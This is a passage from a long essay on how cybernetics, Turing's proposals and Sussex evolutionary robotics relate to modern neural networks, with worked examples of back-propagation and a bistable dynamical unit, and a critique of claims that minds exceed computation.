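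Language models, neural networks that predict the next word of a text, use the same measure. In training, the penalty for each word is in effect log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. But their builders could have taken this measure from Shannon without reading Barlow. Barlow's influence is clearer in research on vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, building on his ideas, trained a system to describe photographs with as few active units as possible, and its units became edge detectors much like those in the brain.

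Albert Uttley, another Ratio Club member, designed machines that learned conditional probabilities by counting:

probability of B given A = (times A and B occurred together) / (times A occurred)

If a light came on twenty times and a bell rang with it on eighteen of those occasions, the machine calculated the probability of the bell as 0.9. If the probability was above a set threshold, the machine would treat the light as a sign of the bell. Husbands calls this work "particularly far ahead of its time".

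IBM's speech recognition group used much the same arithmetic on words in the 1970s, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in "Between the Booms" (*Communications of the ACM*, 2024). Its system guessed each word partly from the words before it. Fred Jelinek, who led the group, was an information theorist, so Shannon is again a more likely source than Uttley.

Counting works poorly with many inputs because every combination needs its own count. Twenty on-off inputs have over a million combinations. IBM's 5,000-word vocabulary allowed 25 million pairs of words and 125 billion triples, but its largest collection of text had about 100 million words, so most triples could not appear in it. Hinton addressed this problem by representing each word as a pattern of activity across many feature-detecting units. What the network learns about one word carries over to words with similar patterns, so a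 network trained on text about cats sleeping can make a sensible guess about dogs. Present-day models estimate conditional probabilities, as Uttley's machines did, but this sharing makes the estimates useful for sentences nobody has written before.

Turing's proposals came closest to present practice. In a 1948 report he described networks of simple, randomly connected units that a trainer could organise, and suggested searching for good machines by a process like evolution. In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He also considered building a system of logic into the child machine, so he saw no need to choose between learning and symbolic reasoning.

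Developers now train language models on text and then further with rewards, which looks a lot like Turing's plan. But his 1948 report stayed unpublished for twenty years, so it cannot have shaped the perceptron. Researchers had read his 1950 paper, but it gave no method for training a network with several layers.

### How back-propagation works

That method was back-propagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, including connections far from the output. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in a 1986 paper in *Nature*.

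Take a network with one input, two middle units called A and B, and one output. The input is 1. The connections to A and B both have strength 0.5, so each unit passes on a signal of 0.5. The connection from A to the output has strength 0.8 and the one from B has strength −0.2. The output is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.3

If the right answer is 1, the error is 0.7. The method then works backwards:

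1. For each connection to the output, multiply the error by the signal that came through it. Both get 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.
2. For each middle unit, multiply the error by the strength of its connection to the output. A gets 0.56 and B gets −0.14, which means that A should have been more active and B less.
3. For each connection from the input, multiply the middle unit's share by the input, which gives 0.56 and −0.14 again.
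4. Change every connection by a small fraction of its result, say a tenth.

The four strengths become 0.835, −0.165, 0.556 and 0.486, and the same input now produces about 0.38, which is closer to 1. In a deeper network, the method repeats step 2 for each layer. Most units also have a curved response, so the method multiplies each share by the curve's slope at that point.

Much of this goes back to cybernetics. The units that add up weighted signals come from McCulloch and Pitts by way of the perceptron, and Selfridge's Pandemonium also learned by adjusting weights. Correcting an error after each attempt is negative feedback. But back-propagation calculates which way to change every connection, whereas Ashby's Homeostat tried new settings at random. The calculation takes one backward sweep, which needs only a few times as much computation as producing the answer, while testing a million connections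 one by one would take a million runs.

The backward sweep has no counterpart in the brain-like machines of the 1940s and 1950s. It applies the chain rule of calculus, and engineers used similar calculations around 1960 to find the best flight paths for aircraft and rockets. It also doesn't work with McCulloch and Pitts's on-off neurons, because it relies on measuring how a small change in a connection affects a neuron's output, and in these neurons such a change usually has no effect.

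Back-propagation does not guarantee the best answer. Hinton thinks Minsky and Papert wanted a learning method with a guarantee, and that critics assumed for years, without testing it, that networks would get stuck in poor solutions. In practice, the method found pretty good solutions, which turned out to be enough.

### Neural networks before 2012

Husbands' 2006 claim of a return to "centre stage" was premature for neural networks. Haigh reports that they drew a flurry of interest in the mid-1990s but remained marginal until the 2010s. In 1995, the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, had one chapter on them out of 27. Bell Labs did use them to read handwritten digits, and its system went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996.

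Symbolic AI had lost its dominance by then, but statistical approaches gained at least as much from this as biological ones did. Statistical methods had become mainstream in language processing by about 1992, and Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks changed how AI researchers handled uncertain knowledge, but neither was a model of the brain.

Husbands had better grounds for his claim in robotics and artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers and machines. The philosopher Andy Clark, in a 1996 textbook, counted artificial life, broadly defined, as one of three main approaches to AI. By the early 2000s iRobot, a company founded by the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his students, had sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners. The biological revival must have looked very large from Sussex, where Husbands and his colleagues were evolving robots. But artificial life faded as a general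 science, much as cybernetics had.

Two later successes made neural networks the dominant approach. In 2009 two of Hinton's students showed that a network could slightly outperform the established technology at one stage of speech recognition. In 2012 AlexNet, which Hinton built with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, greatly outperformed every other entry in the ImageNet image recognition competition. Hinton describes this as the turning point.

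### Data, computing power and the name

Haigh makes a good case against any grand story of continuity. His *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) treats "AI" as a brand that people have attached to a series of unrelated technologies. Twentieth-century AI mostly meant rules that people wrote, while today's AI mostly means networks trained on data. He thinks both are at most loosely connected to human thought. Hinton supports him on the name. In the 1970s "AI" meant symbolic AI, and when neural networks began to succeed, Hinton tried to stop people calling them AI.

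The changing name is evidence against a continuous history of "AI", but much weaker evidence against a continuous history of neural networks, because researchers kept working on networks under names such as pattern recognition and machine learning.

The objection about resources is more serious. When Hinton arrived at Edinburgh, about 40 researchers shared a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, later expanded to 192. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable weights, which take around 240 megabytes to store, over a thousand times the computer's expanded memory. Researchers could not have produced AlexNet on that machine, however much they believed in networks. Papert may be right that the network demonstrations of the 1980s could have run in 1970, but those demonstrations were tiny.

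Still, data alone cannot explain the result in 2012, because the other teams could train on the same ImageNet pictures. Some had specialised methods that researchers had refined for years. AlexNet combined a network of many layers with graphics processors, which provided cheap computing power. The old idea of learning by adjusting connections needed modern hardware to work, and the hardware helped mainly because the method kept improving as networks grew.

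### Proofs that a symbolic program checks

Symbolic methods are still in use despite the success of neural networks. Lean, for example, is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language, step by step, against fixed rules of logic. Its checker works entirely on explicit symbols and does not learn.

In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, to solve problem 728 in an online collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem asks when one product of factorials divides another. According to Nat Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the system's final output was a proof in Lean, which Sothanaphan translated into ordinary mathematics.

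Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist also had rules that determined which steps were valid and heuristics for choosing which steps to try. In the Erdős case, neural networks proposed the steps and symbolic rules still checked them. The combination works well because Lean rejects a wrong step even when the network has made it look plausible. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question Erdős meant to ask, so a person still has to.

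Networks don't always need this help. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. Learned methods have displaced hand-written heuristics in mathematics, while formal checking remains a useful addition.

Hinton tried a different combination at Edinburgh. Other students told him that networks could never be intelligent because they could not do recursion, in which a procedure calls itself and then resumes where it left off. By 1973 he had a network that drew a capital I by drawing a T and then adding a stroke at the bottom. A short-term memory in its connections stored what it had been doing before it started the T. The network worked, but he had to specify what each group of units should do at every moment, and he recalls that nobody in his audience seemed to understand why he had bothered.

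### Acting in the world and learning from text

Present-day machine learning departs most from the early work in its aims. The revival that Husbands described in 2006 included "whole artificial 'creatures'" that had to adapt to real surroundings. In *Coevolution of Biological and Computational Sciences at Sussex*, Husbands and O'Shea describe the hope that the small nervous systems of insects and molluscs could inspire controllers for mobile robots. Some researchers still work this way. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the biologist Hillel Chiel argues that adaptive behaviour comes from brain, body and environment acting together, and points to robots whose reflexes let them cross rough ground without calculating every response in advance.

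Developers first train a language model to predict words in stored text. The model gets feedback on its errors, but its guesses don't affect the words that come next in that text. Walter's tortoise, by contrast, changed what its photocell would detect next when it turned. This difference has narrowed, because developers also train models with rewards and let them run programs, read the results and try again. These models act on an environment, but it is usually software, and they have no body to keep safe or supplied with energy.

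Prediction gives some support to the case for continuity. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* suggests that one could date general AI to the 1940s, when the first cybernetic models learned to predict sequences. That stretches the term "general AI" a long way, but early cybernetics and present-day machine learning do both involve predicting what comes next. They differ in what the prediction is for. Wiener wanted to predict an aircraft's path so that a gun could hit it, and Craik thought people predict events so that they can deal with them, whereas a language model can learn to predict without using its predictions to guide any action.

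Unlike most companies that build language models, the early researchers also wanted to explain brains. Willshaw, who says he is interested only in the brain, thinks it would be "a bit circular" to explain the brain with networks inspired by it.

Husbands discussed modern neural networks in *Robots* (2021). The book explains the networks in driverless cars, including ALVINN, according to *Phil Husbands, Roboty*, Dąbek's (2025) review of the Polish edition. ALVINN was a small network from the late 1980s that learned to steer from a human driver's example. It was trained by back-propagation and drove on a real road, so it belongs to both traditions. Husbands also considered the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, and found no convincing evidence that it was near.

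He wrote this before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Since then, language models have learned to hold long conversations, write software and prove new mathematical results, so his 2021 judgement is weak evidence of how near such a point is now. Husbands seems to have remained sceptical for at least a while. The notes to a podcast by Barrett (2023), in *ROBOTS*, mention his views on "media hysterics" about AI's immediate dangers, though the phrase may be the host's. Hinton had left Google in spring 2023, partly to warn that AI could threaten human existence.

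Husbands' list of selected publications, which runs to early 2026, has no title on large language models. The closest is Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands' *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (2026), which mentions deep networks as one of several systems that can compute no more than a Turing machine can. They suggest that life and cognition may not be wholly subject to that limit. If they are right, a mind does some things that no neural network on a digital computer could fully reproduce, however much text it had learned from.

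## Whether a mind is better explained as a dynamical system or a program

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands' suggestion about the limits of computers is a much stronger claim than Husbands' robot experiments require. A computer could simulate a brain even if the brain works quite differently from a computer program, just as computers simulate the weather. Most of Husbands' experiments concern how brains and bodies produce behaviour. Only his recent philosophical papers address whether minds do some things that no computer can.

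We describe a dynamical system by its state and how that state changes over time. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed. Friction eventually leaves it hanging straight down. This resting state is an attractor, a state or pattern of states that the system settles into. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle, such as the rhythm of walking.

Suppose someone reaches for a cup. On a program-like explanation, the brain stores a description of where the cup is, plans a path for the hand and then moves the hand along it. On a dynamical explanation, the brain moves the arm, the moving arm changes what the eyes see, and that changes the brain's activity, all at the same time. The hand reaches the cup because brain, body and surroundings together settle into that state. On this view, studying the brain alone would leave out part of the cause.

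### A memory without a stored symbol

For a standard continuous-time neural network, Husbands, Shim and colleagues (2021), in *Recent advances in evolutionary and bio-inspired adaptive robotics*, give the equation

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

- yᵢ is the activation of unit i, and dyᵢ/dt is how fast it is changing.
- τᵢ is the unit's time constant. A large value makes the unit slow to change.
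- −yᵢ makes the activation fade towards zero if nothing keeps it up.
- Σⱼ adds up the signals from every unit j that connects to unit i.
- wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into an output between 0 and 1.
- θⱼ is the bias of unit j, which sets how easily it switches on.
- Iᵢ is any input from the sensors.

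Take a single unit that feeds its output back to itself with strength 8, has a bias of −4 and receives no input:

τ dy/dt = −y + 8σ(y − 4)

The unit stops changing when y = 8σ(y − 4). One solution is y = 4, because σ(0) is 0.5, but this balance is unstable. At y = 4.1 the right-hand side of the unit's equation, −y + 8σ(y − 4), is about +0.1, so y keeps rising. At y = 3.9 it is about −0.1, so y keeps falling. Small departures grow because the slope of the right-hand side at y = 4 is positive: −1 + 8 × 0.25 = +1.

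The other two solutions are y ≈ 0.17 and y ≈ 7.83. The slope at both is about −1 + 8 × 0.021 = −0.83, so small departures from them shrink. The unit therefore settles near 0.17 if it starts below 4 and near 7.83 if it starts above.

An input can switch the unit between its two stable states. A steady input above about 1.07 pushes the unit up from 0.17, and once it has passed 4, it will settle near 7.83 even if the input stops. An input below about −1.07 pushes it back down. So the unit holds one bit of memory, although it contains no stored symbol for another part to look up.

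A memory cell in a digital computer is a circuit with two stable states, which engineers label 0 and 1, so the same device can have both a dynamical and a computational description. The computational description is more useful when all that matters is which state the cell is in, and the dynamical one is more useful when the exact values and their timing affect what happens next.

### Robots designed by selection

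Husbands and his Sussex colleagues Inman Harvey and Dave Cliff evolved neural networks to control robots because they wanted to see what would emerge if nobody designed the controllers by hand.

*Seeing the Light* (1994) used a camera that hung from a motorised frame and moved around as a wheeled robot would. Selection shaped both the network and which small patches of the camera image it received. In stages of increasing difficulty, the robot had to approach a large white target, then a smaller one, and finally a white triangle while avoiding a rectangle. It gained points for getting close to the triangle and lost points for getting close to the rectangle.

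A successful controller needed only two patches of the image. A rectangle's vertical edge affects both patches in the same way, but a triangle's sloping edge can leave one light and the other dark. The robot found the triangle by turning and moving until the signals from the patches had the right pattern, without any stored picture of a triangle. It had learned only to use a sloping edge in one arena and did not have a general idea of triangles.

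In their 1995 paper *Circle in the Round*, Phil Husbands and his colleagues analysed simulated robots that had evolved to find the centre of a circular arena using two light sensors. They treated the robot and arena as one system, whose state included the robot's position and heading, and looked for its attractors. This analysis can predict where a robot will end up from different starting points, which is hard to work out from a wiring diagram alone. The analysis is much harder for a robot with thousands of sensors in an irregular room.

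In 1998 Husbands, Tom Smith, Nick Jakobi and Michael O'Shea added a simulated gas to the networks, inspired by nitric oxide, which nerve cells release and which spreads through the surrounding tissue. Each unit had a position on a flat surface, and some units released gas when active. The gas changed how strongly nearby units responded to their inputs, whether or not they were connected to the unit releasing it. On the triangle task, networks with gas evolved into reliable controllers in fewer generations than similar networks without it. This is evidence that the gas made good controllers easier to evolve, but not that the task required it, since networks without gas could also do the task.

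The most detailed comparison came later, in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020), for which Garvie, Flascher and colleagues evolved circuits on a chip with 256 configurable transistors. A string of 6,144 bits set the transistors and their connections, and another 120 bits set five simple visual detectors. The robot had to avoid obstacles, then find a red and black target in an empty arena, and then find it in an arena where obstacles hid it from more than half of the floor.

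All ten runs succeeded at every stage, and the three stages took on average about 260, 1,230 and 5,590 generations. The team used a simulated robot connected to the real chip, then moved the finished controllers to a physical robot. The controllers they measured there scored 93% to 96% of their simulated fitness. The camera was poor and its images arrived 0.6 seconds late.

The team also compared the chip with other controllers on obstacle avoidance, running each one ten times. Some of the figures below are from Husbands and colleagues.

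| Controller | Successful runs | Average generations to success |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor chip | 10 | 617 |
| Simulated continuous-time network with a fixed layout | 10 | 1,806 |
| Simulated array of units that change gradually over time | 5 | 4,056 (successful runs only) |
| Simulated array of simple threshold units | 0 | None within 12,000 |
| Chip with its transistors bypassed | 0 | None within 12,000 |

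The controllers without internal dynamics failed completely, which supports the idea that dynamics helped. But other researchers have evolved obstacle avoidance many times with various methods, so the array's layout may partly explain the failure. The chip's lead over the fixed network is also uncertain. The difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), the two used different genetic codes, and an earlier set of ten runs on the chip had averaged 261 generations instead of 617.

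### Ants, Ashby, Walter and Brooks

The body can also make a problem easier. Desert ants have fewer than a million neurons and vision equivalent to a 0.001-megapixel camera, yet they learn long routes after a single trip. According to Husbands and colleagues, an ant first gets home by path integration, keeping a running tally of the distance and direction it has travelled. On the way, it learns what the route looks like.

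An ant usually faces the way it walks, so each remembered view also records a direction. It can retrace the route by turning until what it sees looks familiar and then walking forward, without knowing where it is on a map. The Sussex team has tested this approach on a mobile robot outdoors. The work is good evidence that navigation can work without a map, but weak evidence against computation, because the robot stores images and calculates how well they match.

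Husbands and colleagues name Walter's tortoises as a motivation for this research. The main difference is that Walter designed his circuits himself, whereas much of the Sussex work uses selection to design them. Ashby's influence is easiest to see in their experiments with chaotic neural activity. The activity makes a robot try many movements until one serves its goal, much as Ashby's Homeostat tried different settings.

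Rodney Brooks had begun a similar revolt against symbolic robotics at MIT in the mid-1980s. Earlier robots such as Shakey built a symbolic model of a room, planned a route through it and then moved. Brooks built his controllers in layers that connected sensing fairly directly to action. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and higher layers could override lower ones. The robot did not need a detailed model of the room because it could keep sensing the room as it moved.

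Brooks designed the layers by hand, while the Sussex group used selection to evolve the organisation. Both wanted the kind of autonomous robot that Husbands (2014) describes in *Robotics*, which must generate its own behaviour and use its senses to adjust its responses to the world. Brooks rejected central models but not computation, since he built his layers from small state machines, which are simple programs.

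### Van Gelder's governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the best-known general argument for the dynamical view in 1995. He compared two ways of keeping a steam engine at a steady speed. A computational governor would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and adjust the throttle, then start again. James Watt's governor adjusts the throttle mechanically, without measuring or comparing speeds or calculating a correction. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the throttle, and when it slows down, they drop and the throttle opens.

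Van Gelder argued that the governor's arms do not represent the engine's speed, because arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other. The governor also has no separate steps for measuring and calculating. If minds work similarly, cognition may not be computation.

The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the arm angle does represent the speed, because it carries information about the speed and the linkage uses it to control the throttle. The mathematics gives him some support. When the governor is turning steadily,

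cos(angle) = g / (l × Ω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and Ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 39° at 48 turns a minute and 57° at 57 turns a minute. Anyone who knows the angle can work out the speed. Van Gelder could answer that this holds only when the speed is steady, since the arms take time to respond. But a slow or imperfect indicator is still an indicator, as a thermometer is.

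The governor shows that a device can control something well without stepping through a program, but not that thinking works that way. The engine constantly pushes on the governor's arms, whereas someone planning a holiday has to think about places and dates that are not affecting their senses. Language is also difficult for the dynamical view, because people understand sentences they have never heard by combining familiar words in new ways. Symbolic explanations were designed for both kinds of problem.

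The Sussex robots provide little evidence about these abilities. Garvie and colleagues evolved circuits that recognised spoken commands and used them to switch the robot between behaviours, but recognising a few commands does not require grammar. Language models on digital computers now use grammar very well without a body, so using language does not require a body. They also learn grammar without hand-written symbolic rules, but neither fact establishes how people learn or use it.

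A computer can also simulate all of the evolved networks. For the single unit with two stable states, a program can repeatedly calculate how much y should change in a very short time and add that to y. Starting from 4.1, the simulated unit climbs to about 7.83, as the equation requires. In his history of machine intelligence, Husbands accepts digital computers as robot brains, and the network in the triangle experiment ran on one. His robot work therefore supports a different kind of program and a different kind of explanation without counting against computers.

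### Whether minds go beyond computation

*Strange (mental) machines* (2025), by Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, starts from the Church–Turing thesis. In its usual form, the thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. Whether every physical process also stays within this limit is a separate question.

They argue that intelligent behaviour has to be consistent, because an organism whose responses were arbitrary would soon fall apart. Consistent processes are mechanisms, and algorithms can describe mechanisms. So even theories that reject the idea that the brain is a computer tend to describe something a computer could simulate. This is true of much of enactivism, a family of theories that connect the mind to a living body's efforts to keep itself going. They think one can describe such a system by a calculation, as one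 can Watt's governor, without supposing that it calculates anything.

They call some of this mechanical intelligence "protocognition". It belongs to systems that are not alive but keep themselves organised, such as certain chemical droplets and patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. In their terms, cognition is the intelligence of living things, and a mind also has experience and purposeful control. They take no position on whether simple organisms have experiences. They want researchers to look for ways to "escape" from models that are equivalent to Turing machines.

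In 2026 Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands developed this into an argument about agency, the ability to decide what to do. They reason that if a computable mechanism determines every change in the brain, no one ever makes a decision, and our experience of deciding must be false. They suggest that living things may exploit some physical influence that no algorithm can capture. Their example of a non-computable process is radioactive decay, which they assume to be truly random. The influence would have to be small, because too much disruption would destroy the consistency that life needs.

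The argument is weakest where it moves from computability to the absence of agency. Many philosophers think a person makes a decision when their own beliefs and wishes cause their action, and a computable process could meet that condition. If someone thinks causes rule out real decisions, adding randomness does not make decisions possible. An atom decaying in a person's brain might change what they did, but it would not make the act more their own. A computer connected to a Geiger counter would also have this randomness, so randomness would not separate minds from machines.

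They also cite the evolved transistor circuits, which used physical peculiarities of the chip and performed worse when the team moved them to another chip or another part of the same one. Simplified circuits and algorithms derived from analysing them did not reproduce the originals' behaviour. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands find it hard to imagine how anyone could separate these dynamics from the material and show that they are computable.

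However, the failure of a simplification shows only that it left out something important. In 2020, Garvie and colleagues more modestly described the discrepancies as indirect evidence that the controllers used subtle dynamics. They also evolved circuits that worked in several areas of the chip, so the circuits did not have to depend on one patch of silicon. The simulated continuous-time networks avoided obstacles in all ten runs, so at least that behaviour is computable.

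Researchers disagree about what kind of evidence could settle the matter. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) treats computability as a logical or mathematical notion, so he holds that any proof that some part of cognition is not computable must also be logical or mathematical. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands reply in effect that mathematics alone cannot establish which processes exist in living things. Both points seem right. Mathematics can show that a function is not computable, but it takes an experiment to show that a brain computes or depends on that function.

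Another possibility is that minds do compute, but in a richer sense than Turing's. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope* defends this view, citing features such as working in real time and richer forms of input and output. This challenges the assumption that every general kind of computation is equivalent to a Turing machine. But a system that responds to new input while it runs may just do a different job from one that takes a single input and stops, and ordinary computers do both.

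Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands call their proposal a conjecture and acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated undecidability in the physical world. The conjecture is worth investigating, but so far they have given little reason to believe it.

### Evidence that could decide between them

Researchers could compare the two kinds of explanation by slowing a robot's neural units without changing their connections, or by adding a delay to its sensors. A program that waits for each step to finish should still choose the same actions, only later, but a controller that depends on staying synchronized with the robot's body should make different movements or fail.

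Similar experiments are possible with people. Babies of around nine months who have repeatedly found a toy at one place often keep reaching there after watching someone hide it at another. Esther Thelen, Linda Smith and their colleagues explained this by the lingering effect of earlier reaches on the next one, rather than by a faulty stored belief about where objects are. They predicted that changing a baby's posture before the toy was hidden at the second place would weaken this effect, and found that babies who had been sitting made fewer errors when someone stood them up. A theory of beliefs about objects would not obviously predict this, so the result favours the dynamical explanation for this task.

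Suppose researchers looking for evidence of symbols found a pattern of brain activity for "cup" that did the same job when a person remembered a cup, planned to fetch one and talked about one. If they replaced it with the pattern for "spoon", and the person then remembered, planned to fetch and talked about a spoon, the simplest explanation would be that the brain uses something like a symbol. A dynamical model could perhaps reproduce the result, but its supporters would need to explain why the same pattern can be reused across such different tasks.

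The evolved chip would be a good place to start testing the claim about non-computable processes. Researchers could simulate it in increasing physical detail and see whether the simulated robot's behaviour came closer to the real one's. If it did, the chip would not support the claim. If a gap remained, they would still have to rule out ordinary physical effects missing from the simulation.
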